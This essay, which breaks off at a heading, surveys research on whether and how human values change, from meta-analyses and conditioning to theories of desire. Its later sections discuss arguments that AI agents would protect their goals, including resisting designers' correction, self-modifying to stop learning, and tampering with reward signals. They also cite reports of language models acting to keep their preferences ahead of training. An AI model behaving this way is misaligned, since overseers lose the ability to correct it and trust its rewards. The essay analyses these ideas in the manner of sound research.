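*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies. The effect of migration (Hedges's g) was between 0.20 and 0.22. Wars and terrorist attacks had a much larger effect on conservation values, 0.94, but this estimate comes from only three samples.

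These figures are hard to interpret because values seemed to change as much with time alone as with migration, or more. When years had passed without any particular event, g was between 0.28 and 0.46. Pop and David also didn't predict whether a value should rise or fall. Their estimates for time are positive for all four groups of values, including groups on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so they probably measure how far people moved in either direction. If so, random ups and downs would add to the total instead of cancelling out, and even people whose values hadn't changed would appear to have changed. The results of the separate studies also varied enormously. The safest conclusion is that large events can change values, but nobody has yet established how much of the change an average event causes.

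### Trying to change values on purpose

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can assign the treatment at random. Milton Rokeach, Schwartz's predecessor, began a series of them in the late 1960s. He asked American college students to rank 18 values, then showed some of them that earlier students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh on the same list. He told them this might mean that students cared a great deal about their own freedom but much less about other people's, and left them to compare this with their own rankings. A control group only ranked the values.

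Students who went through this "self-confrontation" ranked equality higher afterwards, and the difference was still there 15 to 17 months later. They might have guessed what Rokeach wanted to hear, but he also had a measure that did not depend on their rankings. Months after the experiment, the students received a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, an American civil-rights organisation, with no sign that it was connected to the research. More than twice as many treated students as untreated students responded favourably. Most students in both groups did not respond, however. Civil rights was also a central issue on campuses at the time, so friends and events may have helped to sustain the change.

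*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (2014), by Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv, describes three experiments that tried to make students value benevolence more. The experiments involved 142 students in the United States and Israel. Some students did exercises that led them to persuade themselves that helping others is important, appealed to their wish to be consistent and repeatedly brought helping to mind. A comparison group did similar exercises about whether personality can change. The students who did the benevolence exercises came to rate benevolence as more important. In the second experiment they were also more willing to volunteer, and in the third their higher ratings lasted at least four weeks.

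For deliberate interventions in general, Pop and David estimate a g of about 0.5, close to the average effect of pairing in evaluative conditioning, but the estimate is uncertain. For self-transcendence, which includes benevolence, it comes from six samples, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.74. For power, achievement and pleasure, it comes from three samples, and the true effect could be as low as 0.16. The migrants' rebound is also a reason to be cautious about any follow-up of a few weeks. A four-week follow-up can rule out a passing mood, but it can't show that a change will last for decades, as Anna's generosity has.

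### How much of this is conditioning

None of these experiments rewarded people for holding a value, so values can change without the kind of training Anna received. In *The Dual Route to Value Change* (2011), Bardi and Robin Goodwin distinguish two ways values change. On the automatic route, something in a person's surroundings repeatedly brings a value to mind, and the value gradually becomes more important to her without her deliberating about it. On the effortful route, she notices a reason to reconsider, such as an argument or a conflict between two of her values, and thinks it over. Some causes can work by either route. Someone who moves to a new country may slowly adopt its customs, or deliberately work out how to adapt to life there.

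The distinction between the automatic and effortful routes is different from the distinction between conditioning and reasoning. A poster about kindness that Anna passes every day might make her think of kindness more often without being paired with anything she likes, which would be automatic but not conditioning. When she thinks hard about a moral question, some thoughts may persuade her because of feelings she acquired through reward, as Byrnes proposes.

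Rokeach's experiment is difficult to explain by conditioning alone. He believed that students changed because they became dissatisfied with themselves, and that dissatisfaction could work as a punishment. But they had to understand what their ranking implied before they could feel dissatisfied. They could also have removed the conflict by deciding that freedom mattered less to them, or that equality was unimportant. The principle that unpleasant feelings weaken whatever came before them doesn't explain why the students moved equality up instead.

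Migration is a better place to look for conditioning, since a new country may reward different behaviour. Someone who prospered in Russia by seeking influence might find that it only annoyed people in Finland. But the migrants' values began to change back while they were still living in Finland. If rewards explained the original change, it should have lasted as long as they stayed there. Rats in experiments on renewal also returned to their old behaviour, but they had been put back in a place where it had been rewarded. Perhaps life in Finland became less rewarding once the excitement of arriving had worn off. To find out, researchers would need to record what people gain by acting on each value and check whether those gains predict later changes. The large surveys of values did not do this.

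Newcomb's study of Bennington students comes closest to showing that reward can instill values. He found that the students whom others chose to represent the college tended to be the more liberal ones, so liberal views went with popularity. One student told him that she had first become liberal for the prestige, but had stayed liberal because she thought the problems mattered. This is very close to Mill's account of a means becoming an end. But she had also spent those years listening to lectures and arguing about the Depression, and she explained the change by saying she had come to see why the problems were important.

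## Which part of a mind a value belongs to

Adults' values change slowly according to the surveys, but a survey records only what people say about themselves. The Bennington student who came to care about the problems of the Depression might have kept calling herself a liberal after she stopped caring about them, or still cared after she stopped using the word. Whether her values lasted would depend on whether we counted what she called herself or what she cared about as the value.

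A person's values could be at least four things: what her brain treats as a reward, how good an idea feels to her, what she says she stands for, or how she divides up her options. These can change at different speeds, so she may have kept her values by one definition and lost them by another.

### What the brain treats as a reward

In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that wanting something for itself is a brain state distinct from the urges, feelings and shifts of attention it usually causes. They locate this state in the reward system, the circuits that learn from prediction errors. On their theory, a person wants something for itself if her brain is set up to treat it as a reward, so that getting it can strengthen whatever led to it. In their example, the partner of Juan, a novice dancer, smiles when he matches her step. If the smile makes his brain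 strengthen that step, the smile counts as a reward, probably because he wants her approval.

The desire lasts after the moment of learning has passed. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) compares this kind of lasting state to a light bulb, which is still there when it is switched off. So even while she is asleep, Anna can want other people to be well off.

The usual alternative is that wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn objected with the example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man doesn't seem to want the radios on. Someone can also want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does, which leaves her nothing to do to bring it about. Schroeder's best argument is that the usual signs of desire have a common cause. According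 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), he thinks the neuroscience shows that the reward system causes action, pleasure and some kinds of attention, so it makes sense to identify desire with that system.

One odd consequence of the theory is that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. A reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more serious objection. Even if every desire needs the dopamine system to produce action, some desires might not be located there. They might come from a person's judgement of what is best, even if she finds it unrewarding. If Anna gives because she has concluded that she owes it to people, and has to make herself do it, her generosity might not be a setting of the reward system.

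Pober accepts that desires are in the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of it. The system tracks both expected and received reward, and Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with received reward. Pober gives two imagined examples. Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, tries them to please her host and loves them. Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child, buys one as an adult with his mouth watering and finds it far too sweet. If desire depends on received reward, Marge wanted frog legs all along, and Homer had not wanted a Milky Way for years. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge always wanted a certain taste and didn't know frog legs had it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar until he bit into it. He adds that a desire has to move someone before she gets what she wants, but the brain can't register a reward as received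 until afterwards.

The two versions predict different amounts of stability. Arpaly and Schroeder's version implies that much of what looks like a change of values is a change of belief about where to find the same reward, so values may last even when behaviour changes a lot. Pober's version implies that a value weakens as expectations weaken, so Homer's desire should fade over a few disappointing bars, just as a cue loses its value when the reward stops.

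They also disagree about addiction. Addicts' brains keep expecting more from the drug than it delivers. Pober thinks that expectation is a real desire, so the drug has given the addict something new to want for its own sake. Arpaly and Schroeder deny that the desire is as strong as the addict's behaviour suggests, partly because they want to explain why we think worse of a parent who leaves a baby in a freezing car to watch football than of one who does it to take cocaine. The reviewer doubts their view, since a craving may be what a very strong desire feels like.

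### How good an idea feels

A value might instead be the learned valence of a concept, which makes any plan involving that concept seem better or worse. The main argument for this view is that valence directly affects decisions. Peter Carruthers writes in *On Valence* that researchers increasingly see valence as the common currency of all intuitive decisions, in people and other animals. Steven Byrnes adds in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* that someone whose brain attached no valence to a child's suffering would have no motive to prevent it.

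This account also explains why values don't feel like facts about ourselves. Byrnes thinks the moon is cool, and the coolness seems to him to belong to the moon, because he can't think of the moon without getting that impression. In the same way, generosity probably just seems good to Anna, and she doesn't experience her liking for it as something her brain has learned.

But the valence of a concept can change while a person's values, in the ordinary sense, stay the same. Byrnes expects that people who habitually ask what exactly a broad idea such as communism covers will come to feel less strongly about the idea and more strongly about particular features of it. Suppose Anna does this with "charity". She learns that some charities waste their money, and the word stops giving her a warm feeling, but she gives as much as before to the ones that work. It would be strange to say that she had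 lost a value.

If a value is the valence of a concept, we should expect it to drift slowly, because valence keeps spreading between thoughts that occur together. A concept's valence will stay roughly the same until the concept starts occurring with different thoughts. Nobody has tracked the valence of a person's concepts for decades to see how much it changes.

### What a person says she stands for

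Byrnes would find out someone's values by asking them and writing down the answer. He thinks this is how people ordinarily use the word, and he accepts that a person's desires can differ from her values in this sense.

His example is a smoker who wants to quit. The thought of a cigarette often has positive valence, so he smokes. But he also notices that the urge keeps him from quitting, so he comes to dislike the urge. As with the voter and the buses, whether he favors smoking or quitting depends on what he is paying attention to. He thinks mostly of the taste when he is alone with a packet, and mostly of what it means to be a smoker when he talks to his doctor. He sincerely tells the doctor that he is going to quit, then smokes on the way home, without any change in what he cares about.

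Byrnes thinks speech is generally like the conversation with the doctor. Saying "I care about my family" is itself an action, and someone about to say it is thinking mainly about how the words reflect on her, and only vaguely about the distant work of caring for a family. Sincere statements therefore lean towards what people approve of in themselves. Such a value can still have effects. A bad friend who values being a good friend will feel guilty, deny that he is a bad friend, make excuses or avoid the subject. If he does none of these, Byrnes would say he never had the value.

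The best reason to take the smoker at his word is that his words express the side he has taken in the conflict. He regards the urge to smoke as an obstacle and the plan to quit as his own. If we identified his values with whatever moves him most strongly, we would have to say that he values smoking, and he would reject that.

Huckleberry Finn is a hard case for this view. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck protects Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although he was raised to believe that Jim is somebody's property and that helping him is wrong. If we asked Huck for his values, he might name respect for property. Arpaly and Schroeder say that Huck acts well because he wants everyone to be treated with respect for its own sake, even though he couldn't have told us that he wants this.

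### Defending answers they never gave

The values people profess may also be less settled than they sound. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg published an experiment in which 160 people in Sweden filled in a paper survey about morality. Some rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. Others rated issues in the news, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. As participants turned the pages, a hidden slip of paper came away and two of the statements were reversed, for example by changing "forbidden" to "permitted", while the participants' ratings stayed the same. The experimenter then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers.

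Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of the two. More than half argued clearly, at least once, for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The researchers call this choice blindness. People with stronger opinions caught more of the reversals, but not all.

The same group, with other colleagues, tried this on 162 voters during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They secretly altered people's answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, so that the totals placed them in the opposing coalition. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent accepted the false total as their own. Afterwards, as many as 48 per cent seemed open to voting for the other side, compared with at most 10 per cent in ordinary polls. The 48 per cent includes people who were undecided from the start.

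In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues tested whether the change lasts. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same political issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the altered answers. The movement was considerably larger among those who had been asked to give arguments for the altered answer.

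One explanation is that people work out what they think partly from what they seem to have said. But some participants may have noticed the false answer and been too polite to say so. To check for this, the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, but someone who has just defended a false answer may not want to admit having noticed it. Politeness is a less convincing explanation of a shift a week later, though participants may have remembered the false answer and wanted to be consistent. Others may have assumed that they had misread the statement the first time, which is reasonable when the page has their own handwriting on it. And people who gave arguments for the false answer may have found some of those arguments good.

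Even if the researchers are right, a reversed opinion isn't necessarily a reversed value. Someone who opposes surveillance probably cares about both privacy and safety. When the survey shows her supporting it, she can defend that answer by appealing to safety while caring about both as much as before. The experiments on general principles are harder to explain this way, but many people have never had to decide whether harming the innocent is always wrong, and can see reasons for either answer.

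A person's answer about one policy can flip within minutes, but the ranking they give to broad values, averaged over several questions, stays much the same for years. The experimenters altered only answers to particular statements, and they followed participants for a week at most. Nobody has shown that the same method could make someone give up honesty or their religion.

### How a person divides up her options

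Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of a person's values are in the questions she asks before she weighs anything. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, kept the religious law sincerely and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes there is any reason to keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" She also still counts days from sunset and thinks of her week as Shabbat and the rest.

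Nobody can consider every possible lunch, so people have to sort the possibilities into a few kinds and choose among those. How they sort them affects what they choose. If Masha had asked herself "spicy or not?", she might have eaten something else, even with the same tastes and the same food in the fridge.

A good way of dividing up options lets a person make plans that serve what she cares about, without too much effort. Aronowitz uses a measure from cognitive science that puts this roughly as:

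worth of a division = expected result of the best plan it allows − cost of using it

She gives the example of Hamza, who cares about birds and is buying windows. He sorts them into single- and double-pane, although what matters most is whether they have a coating that birds can see. Suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of window, and that they kill the following numbers of birds a year:

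| | Single-pane | Double-pane |
|---|---|---|
| Coated | 3 | 2 |
| Uncoated | 13 | 12 |

If Hamza only asks "single or double?", he chooses double and can expect to kill (2 + 12)/2 = 7 birds a year. If he only asks "coated or uncoated?", he chooses coated and can expect to kill (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Asking both questions would bring this down to 2, which is worthwhile only if he minds the extra thought less than he minds killing half a bird a year.

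Someone might reply that a division only reflects values that are somewhere else. Aronowitz agrees that this is true of some machines. An engineer who builds one robot to trim hedges and another to navigate a maze will give the first a map with hedge heights and the second a simple floor plan. We could guess each robot's purpose from its map, but the purpose came first and explains everything about the map.

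The way people divide things up also has sources other than their present values. In a 2018 experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely than the German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb at that point. Masha's question about lunch comes from values she has since rejected, so it can't reflect her present ones. Aronowitz concludes that the division is itself part of what Masha values, and that she is ambivalent.

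The argument is weakest where it moves from "not a reflection of her present values" to "part of her values". French speakers don't value changes of direction. A caterer who cooks for observant families may ask "meat or dairy?" all day without caring about the answer for herself. Masha may have kept a habit of thought that once served a value, as a retired teacher may still think of September as the start of the year. The evidence is also indirect. Aronowitz knows of no study of whether people's old values survive in how they divide up their options. She infers that they do from research showing that people store such divisions in memory and that memories can be slow to update.

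Aronowitz's strongest reply concerns what people can learn. She describes Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but has a brother who does. Zaid spends so much time with him that he starts to sort things by how they affect birds. If the sorting is only a tool, it is a bad one and Zaid should drop it. If it is part of what he values, he has some reason to start caring about birds openly. Aronowitz isn't sure people will find this intuitive, but she thinks it helps explain how experience could improve someone's values, and not only make them more consistent.

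On this view, values should often outlast a change of mind. To replace her way of dividing up the world, a person would have to re-sort much of what she remembers, and the effort would be wasted if she later changed back. But the divisions can change just from the company she keeps, as Zaid's did, before she has changed her mind about anything.

### Whether Masha's values have changed

Suppose Masha was religiously observant at twenty and an atheist at thirty. If her values are what she professes, they have changed. She would rate tradition lower on a questionnaire than she did at twenty, and it would be hard to trick her into defending her old answer, because she has ten years of her own decisions to check it against.

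If Masha's values are the valences of her concepts, they have changed too, because in Aronowitz's description her feelings now fit a secular life. A real person in her position would probably be less consistent. The word "Shabbat" might still remind her of her grandmother's table, and that memory might make a quiet Friday evening seem a little better.

On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, whether she has lost a value depends on what she wanted at twenty. If she wanted to keep the law for its own sake, and her brain no longer treats keeping it as a reward, she has lost that value. But she may have wanted to do what was right, and believed that this meant keeping the law. In that case the biggest change in her life was the loss of a belief, and at thirty she still wants to do what is right.

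If Masha's values include the way she divides up her options, she has kept some of her old values, because she still asks "meat or dairy?". The other three accounts would let her treat the question as a leftover and train herself out of asking it. Aronowitz thinks she could also settle the conflict by keeping an old distinction. Masha might notice that she still sets one day apart from the other six, ask whether a day of rest is worth keeping, and decide that it is, without going back to believing in God.

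## Whether agents protect the values they have

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced artificial systems would protect their existing aims. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a similar argument and considered how far it applies to people. Psychologists have found that most adults' values change slowly, possibly because people defend them.

### The argument for keeping one's aims

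Suppose a firm offers Anna a job, and she expects that after a few years there she would stop caring about people in need and give much less away. She judges the offer by what she cares about now, so she considers that future worse, even if she would be content with it by then. She therefore has a reason to prevent the change. She needn't care about her own character to have this reason, because staying generous is a means to getting people helped.

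Suppose we score each future by how well it serves Anna's present aim. A future in which she takes the job and keeps her aim scores 100, and one in which the job changes her aim scores 20. She could protect her aim by spending her evenings with generous friends, which lowers the score by 5. The future then scores 100 − 5 = 95 with protection and 20 without it, so protecting her aim gains 75 points. The later Anna might give her own selfish life a score of 100, but we don't use that score.

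Anna may not be sure that the job would change her. If the probability that it would is p, going without protection is worth 100 − 80p on average. Protection is worth 95, so it is better when p is above 1/16, or about 6 per cent. If the change is certain but her friends might fail to prevent it, their company is still the better choice as long as it works more than one time in sixteen. Because she could lose so much, precautions are justified even when the risk is small or the safeguard is weak.

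Bostrom applies the argument only to an agent's ends. The agent should still change its means when it learns something relevant, as Anna does when she finds a better charity. Omohundro likewise expects agents to welcome changes that make them more capable. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on his paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the aim of burning them. It would then work against everything it had wanted, so he expects agents to think very carefully before they alter themselves.

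Sometimes an agent serves its present aims better by changing them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that criminal systems might agree to care about obeying the law to avoid being locked up. If prison would reduce Anna's score to 5, she should accept a change to her aims that leaves it at 20. An agent might also adopt a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter attacks. Bostrom adds that an agent could adopt the aim of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. In each case, the agent still uses its present aims to decide whether to change them.

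The argument also assumes that an agent's aims are consistent enough to rank its possible futures. Omohundro thinks agents have a reason to make their aims consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without getting anywhere better. But people live with many conflicts that nobody exploits. A smoker's desire to quit gives him a reason to get rid of his desire to smoke, but the argument doesn't determine which of the two he should protect.

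### Three ways to judge a changed self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when the argument holds. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug lets the agent replace its goal of getting reward with a goal that scores every situation 1, the maximum. Whether the agent does this depends on how it evaluates the future.

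Suppose the agent averages 0.5 per move when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care, and that each later move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady reward of r per move is then worth r / (1 − 0.9), or 10r, in total. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which on these invented figures would compare their options as follows:

| Kind of agent | How it judges the future | Keep the aim | Replace the aim |
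|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the aim it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present aim, expecting to play as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present aim, expecting to play worse | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its aim at the first opportunity. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its aim and replacing it, so it may replace it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its aim. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent following any of its best plans changes itself only in ways that are harmless by its original standard. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one of an agent's best plans leaves it unmodified.

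The proof applies to an agent that knows exactly what each change to itself would do. It also does not rule out cheating, since an agent that aims to receive reward could keep that aim and tamper with the chess program so that it reports a win after every move.

Successful goal preservation can be a problem when an agent is still learning what to value. If its designers intend its aims to improve with experience, a realistic agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning, because it judges the improved aims by its present ones and sees the change as a loss. It will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its aims. If Anna had been perfectly realistic at four, she might have refused to become the woman she is at thirty-five, who gives away things she wanted to keep as a child.

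We can't avoid this by starting with an agent that has no values, because it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Armstrong (2015) makes this point in *Motivated Value Selection* and adds that an agent that learns its values while it works has many chances to influence what it learns. People can do this without noticing. At nineteen, Anna decided which friends to argue with and which newspapers to read, and she probably chose ones that suited the values she already had.

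### What a learner can foresee and control

To protect a value, an agent has to foresee a change to it, be able to influence that change, and have aims about what happens later. An agent that learns from reward can fail any of these conditions.

Anna at four did not know that praise could change what she would want as an adult. Adults often don't expect such changes either, since people tend to see their own values as fixed, and so they have no reason to guard against them. If a value changes unnoticed, the argument for goal preservation then applies to the new value. Once Anna has become selfish, she has a reason to avoid anything that would make her generous again. The argument therefore predicts that agents will defend what they care about now, which may not be what they cared about ten years ago.

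An agent that foresees a gradual change in its values may still let it happen. Suppose the job would lower Anna's score from 100 to 20 in forty steps of 2 points, and preventing each step would take a separate effort that loses her 5 points. Preventing them all would lose her 200 points to save 80, so she would do better to let her generosity decline.

An agent that foresees a change may also be unable to stop it. In the learning rules described earlier, the size of each change depends on the reward, the agent's expectations and the learning rate, and the agent doesn't directly choose any of these. It can still choose its situations, as the Bennington women who stayed liberal did by choosing liberal husbands and friends.

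Shard theory suggests a more direct method. On that theory, values drift when rewards change the balance between the competing influences on a person's everyday decisions. Reward strengthens the thoughts that the brain treats as its cause, even if something else caused it. A learner might therefore be able to steer the process by choosing what to think about when the reward comes. If someone praises Anna for a donation, she could think about the family it will help instead of the admiration. The praise might then strengthen her concern for the family rather than her taste for being admired.

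In an extreme version, a kidnapper stimulates the reward circuits of a captive's brain to turn her into an addict. If she could convince herself completely that she was rescuing a puppy, the stimulation should strengthen her kindness instead. But she would have to know when the stimulation was coming and get her brain to credit the reward to the imagined rescue. Hardly anyone could do this, and someone who tried it all day would lose touch with her surroundings. The milder version is more practical, but it is a guess based on the theory. Testing it would require an experiment that told some people where to direct their attention and measured what they valued months later.

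The theory also allows for the opposite: a person's existing wishes can bring about a change she would have refused if she had foreseen it. Suppose an atheist falls in love with a religious man. She would never decide to convert just to please him, but she wants his company, so she finds other reasons to go to church with him: it is polite, the music is good, and she can always leave. Each visit brings her his affection, and after two years she believes. On one reading, the part of her that loved him planned the conversion and hid the plan from the rest of her mind. It is simpler to suppose that she took a series of small steps, each acceptable to her, without any part of her planning the conversion.

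### Whether it is irrational to drop an aim

The remaining requirement is that the agent's aims concern the future. Someone who wants only to enjoy the present moment has no reason to protect that want. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that even an agent with a longer-term aim makes no mistake by dropping it, because it can do so without ever failing to take the means to an aim it has at the time.

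In their example, Ronya aims to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this aim, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She does not fail on either day, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the aim on Tuesday.

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her aim. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and it won't get painted unless she presses it. Southan answered that an agent can take its present aim into account and still treat failure as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has that aim.

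Which of them is right depends on what the agent wants. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, she loses something when it stays unfinished, even if she no longer minds. She loses nothing by losing interest if she wants it blue only for as long as she likes blue. People have aims of both kinds. Someone who plans to have ice cream tomorrow usually means to eat it only if she still feels like it. But Anna wants hungry people to eat whether or not she goes on caring about them, so she would be making a mistake by her own standards if she knowingly let her concern lapse.

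Southan accepts that agents might preserve their aims for other reasons. He and his co-authors deny only that every agent must preserve its aims to be rational in taking the means to its ends. Their objection doesn't seem to succeed for an agent that cares how the world turns out. But it does show that the argument can't apply to every possible agent, since some may hold all their aims the way most people hold a plan to have ice cream.

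### People who choose to change

People often do the opposite of what the argument predicts. Bostrom observes that they seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. People also make choices that they expect will change their values. Someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have a child, expecting that she will come to love it for its own sake.

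The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences both teach a person something she could not have known beforehand and change what she cares about. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted is glad they did, but they may be glad only because they are now vampires. A person cannot know in advance what that life is like, so Paul thinks she cannot choose by imagining how good it would be. The same applies to having a first child. Paul suggests that a person can instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

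Paul's argument casts doubt on the figure of 20 in Anna's calculation, since Anna has never been selfish and doesn't know what it is like. But Anna can estimate how much a selfish version of herself would give to charity without knowing how selfishness feels, just as a scientist can estimate how many hours of research she would lose by having a baby. The difficulty is much greater for people who care about the quality of their own lives, because they would have to compare the life they know with one they can't yet imagine.

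In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard considers people who work to acquire a value. A student may take a music appreciation class before she can hear what is good about a symphony. She takes it because she suspects there is something to love in the music, and she hopes to love it for itself. Callard thinks such a person can be rational even though she can't fully explain her reason until she has changed. The student treats her present taste as defective. An agent that judged every future by its present aims would seem unable to do that.

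Defenders of the goal-preservation argument can reply that a higher-order value is guiding the change. Bostrom suggests that someone might want to become a person who cares about another for his or her own sake, or might want the experiences and social role of a parent and accept the change in values as part of the role. Suppose that, by a woman's other aims, staying childless scores 100 and having a child scores 60, but she also gives 50 points to becoming a loving parent. Having the child then scores 110 in total, so she chooses it. Her present aims still decide, as the argument requires, but one of them is about what her later aims will be.

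This reply is convincing when the person had the higher-order value all along. A woman who has wanted since childhood to be a mother is not abandoning her values when she comes to love her baby. But if we credit people with a higher-order value whenever they change, the argument no longer predicts what they will do. To test it, we would need to ask people, before they face the choice, what kind of person they want to be, and then see whether they refuse changes that don't fit their answers.

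Callard would also object that a higher-order value is often too vague to guide the change. The student may want to become a more cultured person, but she can't learn from that wish what to listen for, and she could satisfy it by learning to like opera or painting instead. What she learns from the music directs much of the change. Her present values can explain why she signed up for the class, but they don't determine what she will care about when it ends.

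### Systems whose dispositions come from training

Researchers can watch dispositions form in language models, the systems behind chatbots, by saving a copy at any stage of training and questioning it. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then usually train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference optimisation).

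Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four models of different sizes from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through both stages. They took 550 prompts on eleven topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from an existing set written by people in 75 countries, and reworded any that weren't already questions. At many points in training, they collected five answers to each question. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

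The models took on the slant of the examples they were trained on, although neither of the two sets of examples was meant to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and about 72 per cent of the relevant answers in it were neutral. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers, and 67 per cent of the relevant answers were supportive. The same model trained on Alpaca became hardly more neutral, but the probability that it supported immigration rose by 0.15.

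Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation on two popular sets of paired answers then changed these stances very little, but their figures better support the weaker claim that this second stage usually changed stances less than the first and sometimes changed them considerably. The probability of a supportive answer about climate change rose by 0.01, 0.20 or 0.27, depending on the method. The last two are larger than the shift of 0.15 that they attribute to Alpaca, although that was on a different topic.

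The researchers suspected that the second stage did little because the better and worse answers in each pair mostly differed in style and took similar positions. To check, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked either all the supporting answers or all the opposing ones as better. Training with a method called DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supporting answers were marked as better. When the opposing answers were marked as better, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, another training method, hardly moved it in either direction.

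A stance can survive further training for reasons unrelated to goal preservation. PPO includes a penalty for straying too far from the model that the first stage produced, and when the researchers weakened this penalty, the stances changed more. The method's designers had built in the resistance, so the model did not have to foresee the change or prefer its old answers. Similarly, Anna's values might last for decades because nothing in her life challenges them, even if she does nothing to protect them.

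Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and others, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that the same pattern holds for how safely a model behaves, so the first stage may matter for more than opinions. It would be useful to know whether such dispositions also survive training designed to remove them, since the experiment with opposed answers suggests that this depends on the method. Researchers have also reported that some models act to keep their preferences when they have reason to expect training that would change them.

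None of these measurements shows whether a model has values. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the average stance of its answers, but support for immigration is closer to an attitude than a value. The models also only had to answer questions, without sacrificing any other goal they might have. The neutral answers are especially hard to interpret because the chatbot in the WildChat conversations tended to avoid taking sides. A model that imitates it may have learned to avoid a subject without learning to care about being impartial.

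## Whether a conditioned origin counts against a value

Anna might one day read about conditioning and wonder whether she should trust a value that began with her parents' praise. In his *Autobiography*, Mill describes losing interest at twenty in the aims his education had given him, and he blames the way his teachers had instilled them.

### Mill's mental crisis

From the winter of 1821, Mill wanted to be "a reformer of the world". In the autumn of 1826 he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for happened at once. He realised he would not, and for months hardly anything gave him pleasure.

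John Stuart Mill had learned from his father that people come to love and hate things by association, and that education should connect pleasure with whatever benefits everyone and pain with whatever harms them. He later thought that his teachers had relied too much on praise and blame. Feelings produced this way could last a lifetime, but there was something "artificial and casual" about them, because the pleasure had no natural connection to its object. Someone who habitually analysed her thoughts could separate the two.

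Mill thought analysis would weaken only some associations. A person who thinks carefully about fire and heat connects them more firmly, because fire really does cause heat. So Mill expected analysis to improve people's grasp of causes and of means to ends, but to wear away feelings that had no such basis. He thought those feelings could survive only if they were made practically unbreakable before a child learned to analyse, and that he himself had learned too early.

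He began to recover when he read the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel and cried at a scene in which a boy whose father has died resolves to be everything to his family. He gradually came to enjoy sunshine, books and conversation again. In 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a pleasure in nature and in other people's feelings that he thought analysis could not threaten.

His explanation doesn't fit all of this. Music, which he had loved since childhood, also gave him no pleasure in the worst months, and he doesn't trace that love to praise or blame. He could say that his theory attributed nearly all pleasures, including music, to association, but it is hard to see why his pleasure in Wordsworth was safe. Depression would explain why he lost almost every pleasure at once. It would also explain why he began to care about the public good again, even though his teachers had instilled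 that concern and he had not given up analysis.

Even if Mill was right that analysis had caused his loss of feeling, it had not shown him that his values were mistaken. He still believed that caring about mankind was one of the surest sources of happiness, but this belief did not make him care.

### Brandt's test

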